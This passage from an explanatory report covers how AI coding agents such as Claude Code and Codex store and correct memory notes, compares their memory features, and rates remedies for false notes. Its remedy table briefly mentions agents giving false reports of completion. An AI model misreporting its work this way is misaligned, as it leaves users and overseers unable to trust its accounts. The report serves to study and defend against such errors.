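Another option is to restore an earlier version of the notes. If someone knows when the error first appeared, this can remove everything derived from it, but it also removes every true note written since then. If the AI Village agents had restored their notes after four days of looking for the 93-person mailing list, they would also have lost their other notes from those days. Codex keeps its memory folder in git, a tool for tracking versions of files, but resets the comparison point after each successful consolidation, so a user who wants to go back further needs a separate backup.

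Wiping the whole store doesn't require knowing which note was wrong or when the agent wrote it. According to Vaughan's *Memory Lifecycle Management* (2026), Codex has one command for removing a matching memory and another for wiping them all. Dixit and colleagues found that wiping the memory before each attempt helped in only two of 16 environments. Wiping can also lower performance. With Qwen-3.5-Plus on WebArena, an agent with an empty store completed 44.2% of tasks, compared with 50.5% with ReasoningBank. In Ye and colleagues' shuffled runs, however, ReasoningBank did worse than no memory, so whether a reset helps depends on what is in the store.

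Before deleting any notes, a user can run the same task several times with and without them to see whether the problem goes away when they are turned off. Codex has separate settings for reading old memories and creating new ones, according to OpenAI's user guide *Memories*.

### What Claude Code and Codex provide

Most of these remedies are still research methods or things that developers have to build themselves. In mid-2026, the documentation for Claude Code and Codex described ways to control and edit memory, but no step that checked whether a new note was true.

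| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Memory by default | On | Off |
| Who writes the notes | Claude, while it works | A model, after a session has been idle for a while |
| Truth check before saving | The documentation describes none | The documentation describes none |
| Correcting a note | The user can edit or delete text files | The user can edit or delete text files, but OpenAI advises against relying on this |
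| Reviewing notes | A command opens the folder of notes | OpenAI advises reviewing the files for secrets before sharing them |
| Controlling what becomes a note | The user can turn automatic memory off | The user can also exclude one session, or all sessions that used web search or other outside sources |

Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main notes file into every session, whichever comes first. A false line near the top therefore affects all later work on that project until someone edits it. The interface shows when Claude is writing or recalling a memory, which gives the user a chance to check it. Anthropic recommends regularly removing outdated or conflicting instructions from the files people write for Claude, but this advice doesn't cover the notes Claude writes for itself.

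Codex keeps supporting evidence from earlier sessions, which could help someone trace a mistake. OpenAI also tells users to keep essential rules in ordinary project files rather than rely on memory for them. But the model that merges Codex's notes has no network access, so it can't check a claim against a website or a remote service.

The instructions for correcting Codex's notes are slightly inconsistent. The main guide says not to rely on editing the files by hand. OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the guide to a feature that builds memories from the user's screen, says users can delete or edit these files to make Codex forget something, but shouldn't add information to them.

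For its separate memory tool, Anthropic advises having the agent test a software feature before marking it complete. This comes closer to verification, but the developer has to make sure that the agent follows the advice.

### Choosing how strict to be

A strict filter is likely to reject some of the most useful lessons. If only one of four attempts reveals a rare fault, a reviewer has less evidence for that lesson than for one that all four support. MemGuard's fourth score also favors general advice over facts about one customer or machine. Both methods give reason to expect that rare lessons are rejected more often, but neither study reports whether they were.

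Losing a true lesson is often less serious than keeping a false one, because the agent may learn the true lesson again. But losing a lesson about a rare emergency can be worse, because the agent might not get a second chance to learn it. Later events are least likely to correct notes that rule something out or mark it as finished, so it makes sense to require more evidence for them. Checking these notes early also limits how much the agent builds on them.

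Some notes can't be checked against outside evidence. An agent may never learn why a customer stopped replying, and asking a second model would only produce another guess. The agent can record the last message and the lack of a reply without naming a cause. Such a note is longer than a short conclusion and gives less direct advice, but it lets the agent consider other explanations in a later session.

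The table below gives a judgment of how well the evidence supports each remedy.

| Remedy | Route it blocks | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record facts directly from the program | Misread results and false reports of completion | Moderate: practical examples, but no controlled comparison |
| Extract failure signals or change the instructions for writing lessons | Wrong diagnoses | Moderate: fewer wrong lessons or choices in several tests, with mixed effects on performance |
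| Train the model to update summaries better | False claims that survive rewriting | Weak: small gains in performance, with no direct measurement of the errors |
| EDV's review by different models | Lessons that endorse the agent's mistake | Moderate: fewer bad lessons and better results on new tasks, but an unknown number of lessons |
| MemGuard's stored verdicts | Bad lessons entering the store or staying influential | Moderate: consistent gains in 16 settings, but several changes at once |
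| Show dates, confidence and provenance | Too much trust in a note | Weak: dates had no measurable effect, and labels helped only when accurate |
| Require a check before acting | Acting on a false or outdated note | Moderate: a large effect, but in simulated decisions with a clearly labeled current record |
| Discard lessons after use | False lessons producing more lessons | Moderate: better scores in four direct comparisons, but no proof of the cause |
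| Verify notes early | Errors taking over the store | Moderate: a clear advantage with a very simple agent |
| Let unused notes expire | Old notes returning to the context | Weak: no direct test, and false notes in regular use remain |
| Audit against outside evidence | Repeats of known errors | Moderate for repeats: 13 of 15 in one system; poor for new kinds of error |
| Remove or correct a false note | Repeated use of that note | Moderate: a controlled comparison on selected tasks |
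| Delete derived notes or restore an earlier version | The error returning through copies | Weak: a sound reason to expect a benefit, but no direct test |
| Start with an empty store | All errors held in the notes | Mixed: it helps some agents and removes useful knowledge from others |
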